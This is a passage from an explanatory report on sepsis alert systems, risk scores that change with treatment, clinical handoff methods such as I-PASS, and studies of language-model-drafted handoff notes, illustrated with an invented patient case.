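Another approach is to interrupt staff less often. Ochsner Health in Louisiana sorts patients into four levels of sepsis risk and interrupts their care teams only for the top two, according to *Alert to Action*. This reduces alerts, but staff are not alerted when a patient moves from low to medium risk. A children's intensive care unit in Michigan instead starts with a sensitive alert, as *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes. The alert gives points for changes such as a 20% rise or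 fall in heart rate from the child's baseline. Staff then filter the results with a second screen, followed by a bedside discussion. This design can pick up a change that is large for one child but normal for another, though it means more work for staff.

### How treatment alters the score

Treatment can make a patient look healthier without curing the illness. Suppose the patient in the invented case takes paracetamol at 18:00 and the fever is gone by 20:40, leaving a fast pulse as the only general sign. The raised lactate then no longer triggers the Riyadh alert, because the rule also requires two general signs. Alsolamy and colleagues point out this weakness in their tool, which uses the most recent vital signs and so needs all the required signs to be abnormal at the same time.

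Some scores take into account the treatment a patient is receiving. The Riyadh tool checked whether a doctor had ordered fluids or oxygen. It counted a systolic blood pressure of 88 as a sign of organ failure only if the patient was receiving fluids. *Resuscitation in Oncology* notes that NEWS also includes the use of extra oxygen in its score. A patient who needs oxygen to reach a normal reading therefore scores higher than one who reaches it on room air.

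These adjustments have limits. If fluids raised the patient's blood pressure from 84 to 92, the Riyadh tool would no longer count it as abnormal, even if the pressure would fall again without the fluids. The Mayo Clinic's icon turned green when staff completed the first set of treatment steps, and three hours later it changed to "no sepsis detected" unless something triggered it again. A doctor who had just come on duty might conclude from this that the patient had never had sepsis.

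Treatment can also raise a score. The tool in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* uses antibiotic orders as an input, so ordering antibiotics raises the score by an amount the researchers could not determine. To keep this effect out of their results, they used the score from 15 minutes before the doctor's first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. In practice, if Dr B ordered antibiotics at 21:00 and the score then rose, a colleague might take the higher score as independent support for the diagnosis, although it partly reflected Dr B's suspicion. Wong and colleagues say that using antibiotics as an input may be one reason the first Epic model performed poorly. The second model still uses records of medicines given, according to Dutta and colleagues.

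A harder problem arises when a model learns from patients whom doctors have already treated. Suppose 100 past patients had the same test results, and 40 of them would have gone into shock without treatment. Their doctors recognised the danger and treated all 100, and only ten went into shock. A model trained on these records would estimate a similar patient's risk at 10%. That is a good estimate if the patient receives the same treatment, but a doctor who withheld treatment because 10% seemed low would expose the patient to a 40% risk.

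A low score in a treated patient is therefore weak evidence for stopping treatment. If Dr B starts fluids and antibiotics at 21:00 and the score has fallen to 3% by midnight, the patient may have had a virus all along, or the treatment may be working. To tell the two apart, Dr B needs other evidence, such as blood cultures or a clear alternative diagnosis.

### Do these systems help patients?

Studies that compare patients before and after a hospital introduces alerts often find fewer deaths afterward. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, combined 18 studies and found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death.

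In one of the largest recent examples, 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey introduced alerts based on the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's risk of serious decline every 15 minutes. When a patient reached the highest risk category, the system directly alerted the hospital's rapid response team, staff who come to the bedside of deteriorating patients. Perry (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* that among 23,132 high-risk patients, deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Staff called the team in 37.5% of these hospital stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not increase.

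The fall from 23.1% to 18.6% is a reduction of about 24% in the odds of death. After the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, the reduction was 18%, so part of the improvement came from patients being less severely ill in the later period. The hospitals trained staff and raised awareness of deterioration at the same time, and the researchers credit the whole programme rather than the alerts alone.

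Comparing patients by how quickly their doctors answered alerts raises another problem, because doctors may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or when an infection is obvious, and either could affect survival even without an alert. Johns Hopkins's figure of nearly 20% fewer sepsis deaths matches a study of its Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, which found an 18.7% relative reduction in deaths among patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates that study at serious risk of bias.

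Randomised trials have produced less certain results. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest, SCREEN, which was designed to measure the effect of alerts on deaths. The researchers switched on alerts in one group of wards after another, in random order. The software ran silently on the other wards, so they could compare similar patients with and without visible alerts.

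Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 admissions. Within 90 days of admission, 3.2% of patients on wards with alerts had died in hospital, against 3.1% on wards where the alerts were silent. After adjustment for the ward and the time period, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The adjustment matters because more wards had alerts in the later months, when the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients. On wards with alerts, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% on the silent wards. The benefit is plausible, but the estimate depends on whether the statistical model handled these changes correctly.

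Alerts also led to more treatment. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours on active wards, compared with 6.8% on silent ones. The adjusted odds of a new *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, were 30% higher across the active wards, and the odds of starting dialysis or a similar kidney treatment were 20% higher. These complications were uncommon, but they are reasons to count the harms of reopening decisions as well as the benefits.

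Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, reviewed 28 randomised trials of systems for detecting deterioration outside intensive care. They found no clear reduction in deaths from any type of system. With tools that use statistical or machine-learning models, the odds of death were 22% higher than with standard care, but the plausible range was from 39% lower to 131% higher. For simple rule-based alerts, adding the SCREEN trial made the estimate more precise, but the range was still from 47% lower to 41% higher. Either type of system could therefore substantially reduce or increase deaths. None of the trials directly compared simple rules with more complex models.

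CONCERN, one system in the review, analyses how often and when nurses assess a patient and produces a risk score every hour, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. A worried nurse may check a patient more often before any vital sign becomes clearly abnormal. In a randomised trial, CONCERN was associated with a lower risk of death and, after a correction to the published figures, hospital stays about 4% shorter. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose, which Yin and colleagues suggest may reflect earlier recognition of patients who needed it. A possible weakness is that a reassuring diagnosis could lower the score. If nurses checked the patient in the invented case less often because Dr A had written "viral illness", CONCERN would have less to detect.

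### Scoring again at decision points

A tool can produce a new estimate whenever staff are about to make a decision, instead of running continuously. Hurley, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a dynamic model to estimate evolving risk of major bleeding*, built one for percutaneous coronary intervention, in which a doctor opens a narrowed heart artery through a thin tube. Serious bleeding can follow because the tube usually enters at the groin or wrist and patients receive drugs to prevent clots.

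The researchers trained six models, each with more information than the one before. The first used what doctors know when the patient arrives, such as symptoms and blood tests. Later models added the place where the tube entered, the findings in the procedure room, the choice of drugs, details of the procedure and finally the method of closing the wound. A doctor can still change three of these when the estimate appears. If the estimate is high before the procedure, for instance, the doctor might go in through the wrist or use a different drug.

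Hurley and colleagues trained the models on 2.3 million procedures and tested them on another 554,362. The ability to predict bleeding within 72 hours rose from 0.812 with the first model to 0.845 with the last. The overall improvement was modest, but many patients changed risk category between the first and last models, as the table shows. Low risk means a predicted chance of bleeding below 1%, moderate means 1% to 4%, and high means above 4%.

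| First rating | Last rating | Patients | Share of first group | Patients who bled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (123,712 patients) | Low | 108,548 | 87.7% | 0.4% |
| | Moderate | 14,441 | 11.7% | 1.5% |
| | High | 723 | 0.6% | 12.5% |
| Moderate (270,485 patients) | Low | 82,418 | 30.5% | 0.5% |
| | Moderate | 171,490 | 63.4% | 1.6% |
| | High | 16,577 | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| High (160,165 patients) | Low | 40 | Below 0.1% | 0% |
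| | Moderate | 43,265 | 27.0% | 2.5% |
| | High | 116,860 | 73.0% | 12.0% |

The 723 patients who moved from low to high risk bled about as often as those whom both models rated high. A doctor who relied on the first rating would have treated them as safe. But far more patients moved to a lower category (about 126,000) than to a higher one (about 32,000), so reopening decisions at these points could also spare many patients unnecessary precautions.

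The new ratings would still have missed most of the bleeding among patients first rated low. Of the roughly 750 who bled, about 90 were in the group that moved to high risk and about 210 in the group that moved to moderate. Both models rated the other 450 or so as low risk. Patients whom both models rated low really did have a low individual risk, but there were so many of them that they accounted for most of the cases.

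Part of the improvement may also come from picking up bleeding that has already begun, because patients can start bleeding during the procedure and some of the information in the last two models may reflect this. Hurley and colleagues say that doctors could use those two models only for patients who have not yet had a major bleed. The data came from a registry of procedures between 2009 and 2015. No doctor used the new estimates to make a decision, so the study cannot show whether using them would prevent bleeding.

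In the invented case, the 19:00 handoff would be an obvious point to rerun the sepsis tool, but the lactate result arrives 100 minutes later, and the next decision point might be the transfer the following day. Rerunning the tool at decision points works best when important information tends to arrive just before them, as it does during a planned procedure. On a ward at night, the hospital also needs some other trigger for rerunning the tool between decision points.

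### Reviews fixed in advance

A scheduled review does not depend on a score or an alert. At the university hospital in Leipzig, junior doctors in paediatric surgery read children's X-rays in the evening and at night. The next day, at least two paediatric radiologists reread every image, however confident the first reader was, and the hospital calls a child back if necessary.

*Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* (Deffaa, Pape and colleagues, 2026) used this routine to test whether software would reduce mistakes. On alternate days, the junior doctors could see the output of a commercial tool that marked each X-ray as showing a definite fracture, a possible fracture or none. The study included 667 children.

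| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 405 | 262 |
| Diagnosis revised the next day | 35 (8.6%) | 15 (5.7%) |
| Treatment changed as a result | 8 (2.0%) | 1 (0.4%) |

The risk of a revision was 34% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 63% lower to 19% higher. The study was too small to establish whether the tool helped. The groups were also unequal in size, partly because technical failures disabled the tool on about 16 days, which the researchers counted as days without AI.

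The universal review led radiologists to revise 50 diagnoses, or about one in 13, and nine children, or about one in 74, had their treatment changed. Revisions were still needed when the software was running, so the hospital would have a reason to keep the review on those days. A next-morning review suits X-rays because the image does not change overnight, but it could come far too late for possible sepsis.

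Hospitals also often ask doctors to review antibiotic treatment 48 to 72 hours after the first dose, when blood culture results are usually available and the patient has had time to respond. The doctor can stop the antibiotics, switch to a drug that targets the bacteria the laboratory found, change from a drip to tablets, or continue and set an end date. If Dr B gave the first dose at 21:30, the review would be due between 21:30 two days later and 21:30 the day after that.

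By then the patient in the invented case would be in the other hospital, so the review would depend on whether that hospital had received the date and the reason for treatment. A busy doctor might also write "continue" without reconsidering the diagnosis. A form with fields for the diagnosis and the evidence for it would make that harder, since "viral illness" or "cultures negative" would be difficult to reconcile with another week of antibiotics.

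Such a review protects only patients who have started treatment. If Dr A or Dr B decides not to give antibiotics, there is no first dose to count the 48 hours from, although a missed case of sepsis may be more dangerous than a few unnecessary doses. Dr A could have solved this by writing a review time into the plan, for example "observe, and review at 18:00 with the lactate result". If the result was still missing at 18:00, that would have been a reason to call the laboratory.

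### Searching records for missing follow-up

Software can also search for things that should have happened but have not. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* describes an emergency department that used this method to check for antibiotics, blood cultures and lactate measurements in sepsis care. American quality rules set deadlines for these steps at three and six hours. One hour before each deadline, the system paged the responsible clinicians with a list of everything still missing, so they received at most two pages per patient.

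The team deliberately left out intravenous fluids because the right amount varies between patients. A reminder to give more could harm some of them, as it would have harmed the dialysis patient in Nevada. This type of search works best for steps that nearly every patient in the group needs.

The search also depends on which patients it includes. If the three-hour clock had started for the invented patient at 14:00, a page at 16:00 would have alerted staff to the missing lactate, almost five hours before the result arrived. But if the clock starts only once somebody suspects sepsis, Dr A's diagnosis of a viral illness would keep the patient out of the search. The software could then miss the patients whose diagnoses most need checking.

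A search that starts from abnormal results avoids this problem, because it does not use the diagnosis. For lactate, it could work as follows:

1. Find every patient with a lactate above 2 mmol/L reported more than an hour ago.
2. Remove those who have since had a repeat test, a dose of antibiotics or a new note from a doctor about the result.
3. Send the remaining names to a clinician who can check the records and call the ward.

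A search at 21:45 would find the patient in the invented case if Dr B had not yet responded to the result. This would work even during the sepsis alert's lockout, as long as the hospital ran the two systems separately.

The second step is the hardest to get right. If the software counts opening the result as follow-up, it will remove patients whose doctor looked at the number and then got called away. If it counts only antibiotics, it will keep listing patients whom a doctor has examined and sensibly decided not to treat. A repeat lactate that another team ordered for an unrelated reason could take a patient who still needs attention off the list. The waiting time is also a compromise. After ten minutes, most of the names will belong to patients whose doctors are already responding, while after 12 hours the search may be too late to prevent harm.

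A search for abnormal results also cannot find a test that nobody carried out or a sample that the laboratory lost. To catch these, the software has to compare the tests doctors ordered with the results that came back, and somebody has to be responsible for the tests still pending. Transfers create another gap if the search covers only patients currently in the hospital. It will drop the invented patient the next day, and a blood culture that turns positive after the transfer could sit in the first hospital's records without anyone at the second hospital knowing.

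## What has to pass from one clinician to the next

A handoff is the transfer of information and responsibility for a patient from one clinician or team to another. In the invented case, Dr A hands over to Dr B at 19:00, and the first hospital hands over to the second the next day. A handoff can lose the reasons for a decision while the decision stays in force. It also brings in a clinician who did not make the decision and may find it easier to question.

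In *Cognitive Errors and Risks Associated with Provider Handoffs*, Frye, Adewale and colleagues (2018) describe a 23-year-old woman who had six headaches in two and a half weeks and kept returning to the emergency department. She had no history of migraine, but her brain scans were normal and migraine drugs helped, so migraine became her diagnosis. On one visit, a doctor gave her the drugs again and, at the end of the shift, handed her over as a migraine patient who could go home once she improved.

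The new team found her drowsy and at first blamed the drugs. Three hours after the dose she was still drowsy, and her family said she was giving wrong answers about her own history. The team ordered another scan, which showed a sinus infection that had broken through the wall of the eye socket, with signs of meningitis. She later had a stroke but recovered most of her abilities.

Frye and colleagues think a joint visit to the bedside might have exposed the problem sooner. The first doctor had found the patient fully alert two hours before the shift change and could have seen the difference immediately. The new doctor had not seen her earlier, but was less committed to the migraine diagnosis. A single case cannot show how often a newcomer catches such an error.

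### How a provisional diagnosis becomes a fact

Diagnostic momentum occurs when a provisional diagnosis comes to be treated as fact as it passes between teams. It is related to anchoring, in which a person adjusts too little from an earlier judgement, but it develops across several people. In Kshatri's examples of patients admitted through emergency departments, "gastritis" may conceal a heart attack, "anxiety" a blood clot in the lung, and "known seizure disorder" low blood sugar or bleeding in the brain. These labels are often correct, which makes the exceptions hard to spot.

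Kshatri accepts provisional diagnoses, since emergency doctors have to start treatment before all the results are in. The danger comes when they pass on the diagnosis without saying that it is uncertain. For the "anxiety" patient, Kshatri suggests telling the next team that the pulse is still fast and that nobody has fully ruled out a clot.

In the invented case, Dr A writes "viral illness" at 14:00. Dr B copies it into the evening notes, and the next day another doctor puts it in the transfer letter. The second hospital then has three documents with the same diagnosis, all based on one examination and one score calculated without a lactate. Treating them as three opinions would be another way of counting the same evidence more than once. If the tool's 4% score influenced Dr A, then Dr A's diagnosis and the tool's low risk estimate are also partly the same evidence.

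Kshatri argues that a safe handoff transfers the patient, the facts, the current diagnosis and the responsibility for reassessing the patient. This four-part framework is Kshatri's own, and nobody has validated it. Responsibility for reassessment is probably the easiest part to lose, because its absence is less obvious than a missing patient or a blank form. For example, Dr A may go home assuming that Dr B will examine the patient again, while Dr B assumes that Dr A has settled the diagnosis.

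Kshatri recommends handing over the first and latest vital signs, and the treatment given in between, because fluids or paracetamol can make a patient look better than they are.

### I-PASS, item by item

I-PASS is a script for handoffs, and each letter stands for something the two clinicians should cover. The items below follow AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality:

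- Illness severity: the outgoing clinician calls the patient stable, unstable or a "watcher", which is someone who looks all right now but could get worse. Dr A's patient is a watcher.
- Patient summary: this covers why the patient came in, what has happened since, the treatment plan and the current assessment.
- Action list: each task needs a time and an owner. "Check lactate" has neither.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning: the outgoing clinician explains what might happen and what to do about it, ideally in the form "if this happens, do that".
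- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming clinician sums up what they heard, asks questions and repeats the main tasks.

The action list names who is responsible for a pending result, and the contingency plan should state what would trigger reopening the decision. During the synthesis at the end, the clinicians check that Dr B has understood the handover. This is also a good time for Dr B to ask why Dr A is so sure that the illness is viral.

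The main trial is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). It took place at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada, none of which had a standard handoff programme. Junior doctors learned I-PASS in a two-hour workshop, practised it in simulations and received feedback from senior doctors. Researchers compared 5,516 admissions in the six months before the change with 5,224 in a six-month period afterwards, matched by time of year. Nurses searched the records for possible errors, and two doctors classified each one without knowing which period it came from.

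| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The changes in medication errors and unpreventable harm were small enough to be due to chance. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient. The trial had no control hospitals, so something else may have improved over the same period. But unpreventable harm barely changed, as one would expect if better communication was responsible. Three of the nine hospitals saw no significant fall in errors, although their handoffs also became more complete.

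The developers later took I-PASS to 32 hospitals, mostly to internal medicine and children's wards. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports that clear contingency plans in spoken handoffs rose from 29% to 78%, and good summaries by the receiver rose from 31% to 83%. Junior doctors reported 47% fewer cases of harm from poor handoffs. They knew about the programme, which may have affected what they reported. Several of the researchers also have a financial stake in a company that teaches I-PASS, although they designed the study before the company existed and left the analysis to statisticians with no ties to it.

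Studies by other teams have been less encouraging. In orthopaedic surgery, 70% of staff who answered a survey felt handoffs and safety had improved. But *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* found no significant change in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium among nearly 2,000 patients. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of handoffs within hospital units, found two randomised trials of I-PASS, neither of which showed a significant improvement in patients' outcomes. Some of the outcomes, such as length of stay, depend on so many other things that a better handoff might hardly affect them.

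AHRQ concludes with moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and harm, but notes that nearly all the favourable evidence comes from its developers. AHRQ has low certainty about SBAR, an older script (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). I-PASS is therefore a sensible starting point for Dr A and Dr B. The evidence that it makes handoffs more complete is stronger than the evidence that it prevents harm. These studies counted errors and complications, not how often the next doctor reopened a wrong diagnosis.

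### What an AI-assisted decision adds

I-PASS has no item for the output of a decision-support tool. There seems to be no tested standard for handing over a decision that relied on such a tool, so the list below is a synthesis. The first four items address weaknesses of the tools, and the last three come from I-PASS and Kshatri's advice.

| What to hand over | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|
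| The output and its time | Treating a 14:00 score as current at 19:00 |
| Data the tool did not have | Reading 4% as if the lactate had been normal |
| The tool, its version and what it predicts | Judging the score by another tool's threshold |
| Whether the clinician agreed, and why | Counting the score and the clinician's view as separate evidence |
| Diagnoses that are still possible | Accepting "viral illness" as settled |
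| Triggers for reopening | Failing to see that a new result matters |
| An owner and a deadline for each pending result | Assuming that the other doctor will check it |

The clinician's reasons matter even more after the clinician has disagreed with the tool. Suppose the tool puts the risk of sepsis at 30%, but Dr A judges that a long-standing heart rhythm problem explains the fast pulse. If Dr B saw only the 30%, the obvious response would be to repeat Dr A's work or start antibiotics. Dr B wouldn't know about the warning at all if the notes recorded only "viral illness". If the handoff includes Dr A's reason, Dr B can check whether it still holds, and a new fever or falling blood pressure would be grounds for doubting it.

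Pending results need the most exact wording. Kshatri contrasts "CT abdomen pending" with a version that gives the reason for the scan (an infected and blocked kidney) and the findings that should lead the team to call a urologist. A safe handoff also names the person who will act. Such details are easy to leave out. In *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality*, an audit of transfers from the emergency department at a Sudanese teaching hospital, only two of 13 responses at the start recorded any mention of pending tests, though the sample was tiny. In a larger audit at another hospital in Sudan, *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine*, observers heard the severity of the illness stated in 21.6% of 37 handoffs before training.

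Naming one person as a task's owner causes difficulty when the task outlasts their shift. If Dr B owns a blood culture that takes two days, the task has to move to someone else at every shift change. Assigning it to "the team" leaves it without an owner. It may be safer to give long-running tasks to a role, such as the day doctor for the ward, as long as somebody always fills it.

Seven extra items per patient would be a lot to say aloud when Dr B is taking over dozens of patients. Software could fill in the time of the output, the version and which data were missing, since it already has that information. Dr A would have to supply the rest, but could skip it for patients whose scores did not affect the plan.

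### Dr A's handoff, done badly and done well

Suppose a nurse drew blood for the lactate test at 13:50, and at 19:00 there is still no result. Dr A has also answered "no" to a separate alert based on vital signs, which started a 12-hour lockout. A poor handoff might be:

> Viral illness. Sepsis score low. Observe overnight, bloods pending.

All of this is true. But Dr B would not learn that the score is five hours old, that it left out the lactate or that the lactate is among the pending tests. "Observe" comes without any sign to look for, and nobody has agreed to chase the blood results. A better version follows I-PASS and adds the missing items:

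> This patient is a watcher. At 14:00 the temperature was 38.7, pulse 100 and blood pressure 124/76. At 18:45 the temperature was 37.2 and the pulse 98, but the patient had taken paracetamol at 18:00. I think it's viral, because the patient has a cough and sore throat and their partner has the same symptoms, but I haven't ruled out pneumonia or early sepsis. At 14:00, without a lactate result, version 2 of the sepsis tool gave a 4% risk for the next 12 hours. I agreed, but I saw the score before I examined the patient, so don't treat my agreement as an independent opinion. We took blood for the lactate at 13:50 and the result still isn't back. Please take that over now. Ring the lab, and send a new sample if they have nothing by 19:30. If the lactate is above 2, the systolic pressure drops to 100, the breathing rate reaches 22 or the patient becomes confused, examine them again and reconsider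 antibiotics. Please see them at 21:00 even if nothing changes. The vital-signs alert can't repeat before 02:05, because I answered "no" at 14:05.

Dr B then repeats the main points: the illness is probably viral, sepsis is still possible, the lactate result needs chasing now, and the patient needs to be seen at 21:00. The handoff takes well under the two and a half minutes that doctors in the I-PASS trial spent on each patient. It gives Dr B a reason to ring the laboratory at 19:00 instead of waiting for a result that may never appear.

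Even after hearing the better version, Dr B could become more confident in the wrong diagnosis, because Dr A's explanation is persuasive and the partner's illness makes a virus sound even more likely. The fixed time for seeing the patient helps because it does not depend on Dr B having doubts. Dr B could also examine the patient before reading the score.

### Handoff notes written by language models

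Since a good handoff takes time to prepare, hospitals have tried using language models to draft it. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test. It used 1,600 patient records from a New York hospital, 1,500 of them to train a system built on Llama 2, a small model by current standards. The system used fixed rules to copy laboratory results, vital signs and medications into the note, and the model wrote the parts that needed judgement, such as the patient's story, the possible diagnoses and the immediate plan.

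Three emergency physicians then rated notes for 50 of the patients. The model's notes averaged 4.06 for safety and the physicians' notes 4.50, on a scale where 5 means no identified risk to the patient. The raters assumed the worst case, in which nobody corrected the note before use. They found very few invented facts, and none that posed more than a mild risk. Omissions and faulty logic were more serious, with omissions receiving the second-worst safety score in 8.7% of ratings of the model's notes and faulty logic in 7.3%. Neither problem received that score in the physicians' notes.

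Automatic measures gave the opposite ranking. The model's notes scored higher, largely because they shared more wording with reference notes that the research team had edited. Shared wording is a poor guide to safety, because a note can have nearly all the wording of a good one and still leave out the pending lactate.

In a newer study, physicians preferred a model's work, but on a narrower task. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote the single sentence that introduces a patient at the top of an emergency note. Twenty-one emergency physicians compared its sentences with the original doctors' in 99 cases, without knowing which was which. They rated the model's sentences higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and usefulness (3.88 against 3.21). They preferred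 the model's sentence in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, with 11 ties.

The comparison may have favoured the model. The raters could check facts only against the notes that the model had received, so they might have marked something true that a doctor had learned from the patient as a mistake. The sentences also covered mainly the patient's history and reason for the visit, and left out most of what a handoff needs, such as pending tests and triggers. In an early version, the model often presented past events as part of the current visit, so Golchini and colleagues added examples written by physicians to its instructions. A similar error in a handoff could present a normal lactate from last year as today's result.

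Uncertainty may be the hardest thing for a model to pass on. Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find it in 203 artificial conversations between nurses (*AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*). Two experienced nurses first marked the passages that expressed uncertainty, including hedges such as "I think", vague times such as "later today", and tasks with no clear owner, such as "bloods to be checked later".

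The best model, GPT-5.2, found 56% of the uncertain passages in the test conversations, and only 32% of its marks were correct. It did much better when a nurse openly admitted not knowing something, such as a patient's allergies. It found 80% of those statements, and 89% of its marks were correct.

The nurses hardly agreed on what counted as uncertain. Their agreement was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.75 when they marked which topics the conversation covered. Conway and colleagues kept only the passages that both nurses had marked, so the model may have lost points for flagging doubts that one nurse had also marked. A newer model might score higher, but the disagreement about the right answer would remain. Asking Dr A directly "What have you not ruled out?" would probably work better than having software infer doubt from Dr A's wording.

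Models may be more useful for checking that a handoff is complete, but a wrong tick can be dangerous. GPT-5.2 was wrong about a quarter of the time when it ticked the item on the nurses' checklist for the patient's current status, including pending tests. Conway and colleagues warn that a wrong tick could falsely reassure staff, whereas a missed one would usually just prompt an unnecessary question. They suggest showing undetected items as things to check and linking every detected item to the words it was based on. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes models trained to find gaps in SBAR notes. One caught about three-quarters of the notes with missing safety information, though a language model had written all the notes.

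Some hospitals already use such drafts. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in several Taiwanese hospitals. According to *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), the system saved nurses time, but they had to check everything the model wrote. The same paper mentions a review in which emergency staff found omissions and misleading descriptions in AI-written handoffs.

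Checking a draft against the record will miss mistakes that are already in the record. If Dr A's note gives "viral illness" as the diagnosis, a faithful summary will repeat it. Hospitals could reduce this risk by having the draft show who made the diagnosis, when, and which results have arrived since.

### Shift changes, wards, home and other hospitals

A shift change is the simplest kind of handoff, since the patient, the ward and the software stay the same. But it happens at a fixed time, whatever the patient's condition. The lactate result is missing and the paracetamol is masking the fever, so 19:00 is a bad time for Dr A to leave. Dr A could stay a few minutes to see the patient with Dr B, as Frye and colleagues recommend.

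Patients usually move to another ward because they need a different kind of care, and the whole team changes. AHRQ treats these transfers as a separate problem and left them out of its review of I-PASS. Who takes over also depends on the health system. According to Kshatri, it is often a hospital generalist in the United States, an acute medical team in the United Kingdom and a named consultant in many large Indian hospitals. It may be unclear who is responsible for a patient whose illness falls between two specialties.

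Patients also wait between being accepted by a ward and getting a bed. If the lactate result came back while the patient was waiting in a corridor, the emergency doctor and the ward doctor could each think the other was responsible for it. The handoff should therefore include the time or event at which responsibility moves, such as the patient's arrival on the ward.

At discharge, the patient takes over part of the monitoring. A discharge summary usually covers the hospital stay, the final diagnosis and follow-up care, according to *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025). But the diagnosis may still change if a blood culture result is pending. The hospital's repeated scoring stops when the patient leaves, so the triggers for reopening the decision must be signs that someone at home can notice, such as confusion, fast breathing or passing very little urine. The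 patient also needs a number to call. If the family doctor is to follow up the culture, the hospital should confirm that the doctor has agreed, because a line in a letter may go unread for days.

The old score may mean little at a hospital with different software or with the same model tuned differently. The transfer letter should therefore give the measurements behind the score, with their times. For the lactate, it should give the times of both the sample and the report.

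Suppose Dr B examined the patient after the lactate result, took blood cultures and gave antibiotics at 21:30. A low score from the second hospital's tool the next day would not show that the danger had passed, because treatment could have lowered the score and the tool might not have access to earlier results. The letter should list the antibiotics, fluids and paracetamol with their times, explain why Dr B started antibiotics, and give the date of the 48-to-72-hour review, which is now the second hospital's responsibility.

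The second hospital's software will have no record of the first hospital's alerts or how doctors there responded to them. This helpfully removes the lockout, but the history of warnings will also be lost unless somebody writes it down. The blood cultures are still in the first hospital's laboratory. Someone at that hospital has to agree to phone through any positive result, and someone at the second has to call the laboratory if no news has come by an agreed time.

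## How clinicians revise a judgement that an AI helped to form

When Dr B sees the raised lactate at 20:40, the record already contains the tool's 4% risk estimate and Dr A's judgement of "viral illness". On the figures used earlier, the risk is now 14.3%. Dr B will probably adjust the earlier judgements by feel rather than calculate the new risk. Clinicians can get this adjustment wrong in several ways, and a remedy for one error may do little for another.

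### Anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias

*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) separates anchoring, which is adjusting too little from an earlier judgement, from confirmation bias, which is looking for evidence that fits a belief and discounting evidence that doesn't. Confirmation bias requires a belief to confirm, whereas even a random number can act as an anchor and pull people's estimates towards it. A third problem is automation bias, in which people accept software's output without checking it, or miss something because the software did not flag it.

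| Bias | What Dr B might do at 20:40 |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Raise the risk from 4% to 7% when the evidence supports 14% |
| Confirmation bias | Ask again about the partner's cold, and blame the lactate on a sample that stood too long |
| Automation bias | Do nothing because the sepsis tool has sent no alert |

In all three cases the patient is still diagnosed with a virus, so the diagnosis alone does not show which bias led to it. Martínez and Martínez recommend recording what clinicians suspect before they receive a misleading cue, then watching which tests they order. A doctor who orders only tests that could support the favoured diagnosis shows confirmation bias. Many experiments skip these steps, so studies of "anchoring" often mix anchoring with confirmation bias.

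A common measure of how far advice moves someone is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose Dr A puts the risk of sepsis at 12%, then sees the tool's estimate of 4% and settles on 8%. The weight Dr A gives the tool's estimate is (8 − 12) ÷ (4 − 12), or 0.5. Ignoring the tool would give a weight of 0, and adopting its estimate would give 1. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is sensible, so a weight of 0.5 is not necessarily a bias.

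Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, although sensibly averaging the two estimates would produce much the same pattern. Wrong AI advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%, which is clearer evidence of harm. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Overall, the experts still did better with the AI than without it.

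### An early label in emergency care

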